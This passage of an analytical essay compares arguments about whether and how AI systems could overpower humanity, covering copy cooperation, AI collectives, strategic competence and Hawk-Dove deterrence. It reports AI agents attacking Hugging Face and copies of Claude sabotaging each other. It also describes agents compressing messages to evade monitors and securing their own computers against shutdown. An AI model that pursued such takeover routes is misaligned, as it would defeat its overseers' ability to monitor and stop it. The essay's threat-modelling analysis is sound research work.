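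Karnofsky argues that if AI systems joined forces against humans, it wouldn't help that they belonged to rival companies and governments, which some people hope would keep one another in check. He is right, but he only assumes for the sake of argument that the systems would cooperate. The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated when they faced the same obstacle, whereas copies of Claude with conflicting tasks sabotaged one another.

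In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that the number of copies of an AI system is an inadequate measure of what the copies can do as a group. Copies need energy, local information and permissions, they may not coordinate reliably, and they may share the same weaknesses.

How much the shared weaknesses matter depends on the work. If 300 million copies write different programs, each adds something. If they all judge the same question, such as whether people would notice a revolt, they may all make the same mistake. When the errors of any two copies have a correlation of *r*, averaging the judgments of *n* copies is only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

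*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

Even if *r* is just 0.01, 300 million copies are equivalent to only about 100 independent judges. Karnofsky's estimate is therefore more convincing as a measure of how much work the copies could do than of how wisely they would choose when to act.

### The group as the source of power

In *AGIs as collectives* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a very wide range of intellectual tasks. He thinks people should look at the combined intelligence of a group of AGIs as well as the intelligence of each member. He argues that humans took over the world from the chimpanzees because cultural evolution made millions of humans much more intelligent as a group, not because any single human was intelligent enough to do it.

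Ngo expects that developers who train only one AI system will still create a group, because they will want many copies of it working and sharing what they learn. Such a group could change its own rules and division of labour, which is much easier than rearranging a brain. The advantage of a single large system is that training makes its parts fit together closely. Ngo thinks that, for the same reason, one human with a brain twice the normal size would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together.

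He doesn't conclude that a group would be more dangerous than an equally intelligent single system. Its members might have different goals, which would make the group less able to pursue any one of them. But competition within a group can harm outsiders, as when competition between companies makes humans more dangerous to chimpanzees.

People might also be able to monitor a group of agents by reading its messages, and Ngo suggests that limiting how much the members can send would make the group easier to understand. A commenter replies that the agents would compress their messages until they looked like random noise to anyone who couldn't decode them.

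Grace also thinks human power comes from the group, but she is less sure that AI systems would share in it. People could deny them jobs, property and legal rights. If companies sold the AI systems' work and kept the income, everyone would benefit from the systems' discoveries, and the systems would have no private fortune or secret technology.

However, she guesses that AI systems would easily surpass humans at learning from humanity's store of information and at coordinating with one another. If so, they might be in an even better position than if individual intelligence were what mattered. The point that human power comes from accumulated culture is therefore a strong objection to the idea that one clever machine could take over, but it could make a takeover by a large group of AI systems more plausible.

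Grace adds that the usual argument about AI risk would apply equally to corporations, which pursue goals and achieve far more than any individual, yet people mostly keep them under control. One possible reason is that corporations consist of people, who can report a crime or refuse an order. The comparison becomes less reassuring as companies replace staff with AI agents, especially if the agents cooperate against the company's owners.

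### Strategy against people who respond

In *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, agents count as "strategically superhuman" only if they combine intellect with cooperation, outdoing the best human groups at both predicting people and winning them over. The best chief executives, military officers and statesmen have these skills, so the essay's main concern is AI systems that developers build to do those jobs.

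An AI could be very good at AI research without having these skills. If AI systems rapidly redesigned themselves, they would have to learn about people mostly from records, because living people would respond too slowly to take part in training. The essay describes it as implausible that this would prevent superhuman strategy, but leaves the question open in principle.

Sienicki and Sienicki similarly distinguish task capability, the ability to solve technical problems, from strategic competence, the ability to act effectively where others respond. Strategic competence means anticipating those responses, allocating resources, revising plans and adapting when the first attempt fails. For example, a system might design an excellent vaccine but be unable to get a hostile parliament to fund it.

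They accept that technical skill and strategic competence can overlap, and that an AI could cause a disaster without any strategic competence, since a single mistake can have enormous consequences. But they see strategic competence as particularly important when an AI has to maintain its influence or get around people who try to stop it. Lasting control over people who resist would require both abilities. Their paper develops concepts and reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how far the technical skills of actual AI systems exceed their strategic competence.

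A commenter on the strategy essay objects that a brilliant agent on a laptop with little money is no threat. The essay's author replies that the definition of strategically superhuman includes the resources an agent needs to act. This answers the objection but makes the essay's main claim less informative. If agents meet the definition only once they can outdo the strongest human groups, hostile ones would endanger people almost by definition. It is harder to explain how an agent on a laptop could reach that position.

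AI tools could also make people better strategists. Grace argues that advanced AI should be compared with people who have the latest tools, and that the difference between the two might be small for large, important tasks. The strategy essay replies that AI agents could use most of the same tools, except those that improve human brains. Which side gained more from shared tools might depend on who could act on good advice faster and whether the tools were trustworthy.

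### Whether intelligence leads to dominance

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's head of AI, tweeted that it is a fallacy to equate intelligence with dominance, because the smartest people don't dominate everyone else. He argued that the drive to dominate evolved in social species with hierarchies, such as humans, baboons and wolves, and that orangutans, which are clever but not social, lack it. He expects people to design AI systems to be like a politician's brilliant staff, who mostly don't want their leader's job.

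Much of this is about what AI systems would want rather than what they could do. The comparison with staff is weaker than it looks as a claim about ability. Politicians can control cleverer advisers partly because police officers and judges would stop an adviser who tried to take over, and AI systems might do those jobs too. Some trusted subordinates have also become dictators.

Grace uses data to support the same distinction between intelligence and power. She cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and says that elected representatives are only slightly smarter than average. She also argues that people differ widely in ability, in response to the objection that humans are too similar for such comparisons to show what a much larger difference would do. Her example is that the best chess players are about 2,000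 rating points above the worst, which may be as large as the gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random.

Chess ratings show that humans can differ greatly in a skill. But people with a high IQ live under the same laws as everyone else and mostly don't try to take over, so their salaries are weak evidence of what a much more intelligent group could do if it tried.

In the discussion under *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a commenter makes a different objection. In chess, one player's loss is always the other's gain, whereas in many real conflicts both sides lose if they fight. Biologists study this with the Hawk-Dove game. Two equally strong animals both want something worth *V*, and if they fight, one wins it and the other suffers an injury that costs *C*. On average, each can then expect

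(*V* − *C*) / 2

An animal that retreats gets nothing, but it avoids injury. If *V* is 4 and *C* is 10, a fight is worth −3 to each animal, so retreating is better if the opponent is certain to fight. A less intelligent side can therefore win by making it obvious that it won't back down. The commenter notes that during the Cold War some people argued for automatic nuclear retaliation on similar grounds.

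People might deter AI agents in this way, for instance by committing to shut down the agents' computers whatever the cost to the economy. That would work only while people could carry out the threat. If the agents secured their own computers and power supply, they would have less to lose in a fight and might find one worthwhile. Intelligence could help the agents reach a position where they no longer had to fear a fight, though it wouldn't win such a contest directly.

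Cooperation alone isn't enough either. Another commenter says that ants cooperate very well and might win if they had bigger brains. This suggests that better coordination among AI systems would matter most if they could also plan and use what they learned together.

### Disagreements about facts and about combinations

The four positions make different demands on AI systems:

| | Yudkowsky and Soares | Karnofsky | Ngo | *Not all capabilities will be created equal* |
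|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Main capability** | World-modelling, which leads to new technology | Cooperation among copies | Cooperation and shared knowledge | World-modelling and winning over people |
| **Ability of each agent** | Far above human level | About human level | Generally intelligent | Better at strategy than the best human groups |
| **Number of agents** | One might be enough | Hundreds of millions | Many | One might be enough |
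| **What would most weaken the argument** | Experiments and production remain slow | Copies don't act together | Members' goals conflict | People deny agents money and access |

Some of the disagreements are about facts. It is fairly easy to measure how many copies a set of computers can run. Experiments can also test how well copies cooperate when their tasks conflict, how much they miss by learning mainly from text, and whether they can predict and persuade people over months. It is much harder to find out how quickly a far more intelligent system could invent new weapons, because no such system exists yet to test.

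Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Grace and Karnofsky could agree that 300 million copies were running and still disagree about whether such numbers make up for having no property or legal rights. In the argument from superior technology, intellect can replace almost everything else, including allies and starting resources. In Karnofsky's argument, numbers can replace superior intellect, but only if the copies cooperate. The strategy essay's argument also depends more on a combination of abilities, since its agent needs to understand people, win their support and plan over years.

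Sienicki and Sienicki leave this question open. They write the potential of an autonomous AI to cause large effects as

*g*(*C*, *A*, *X*, *P*, *S*)

where *C* stands for capability, *A* for autonomy, *X* for access to the outside world, *P* for persistence and *S* for strategic competence. They don't say what the function *g* is or assume that every factor has to be high. That is reasonable given how little evidence there is, but it means that their model can't predict whether a brilliant agent with little access would be more dangerous than a mediocre one with a great deal.

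Researchers can't answer that kind of question by testing one capability at a time. They would have to vary at least two together. For example, they could give a few strong agents and many weaker ones the same computing budget and the same human opponents, then repeat the contest with different amounts of money and access.
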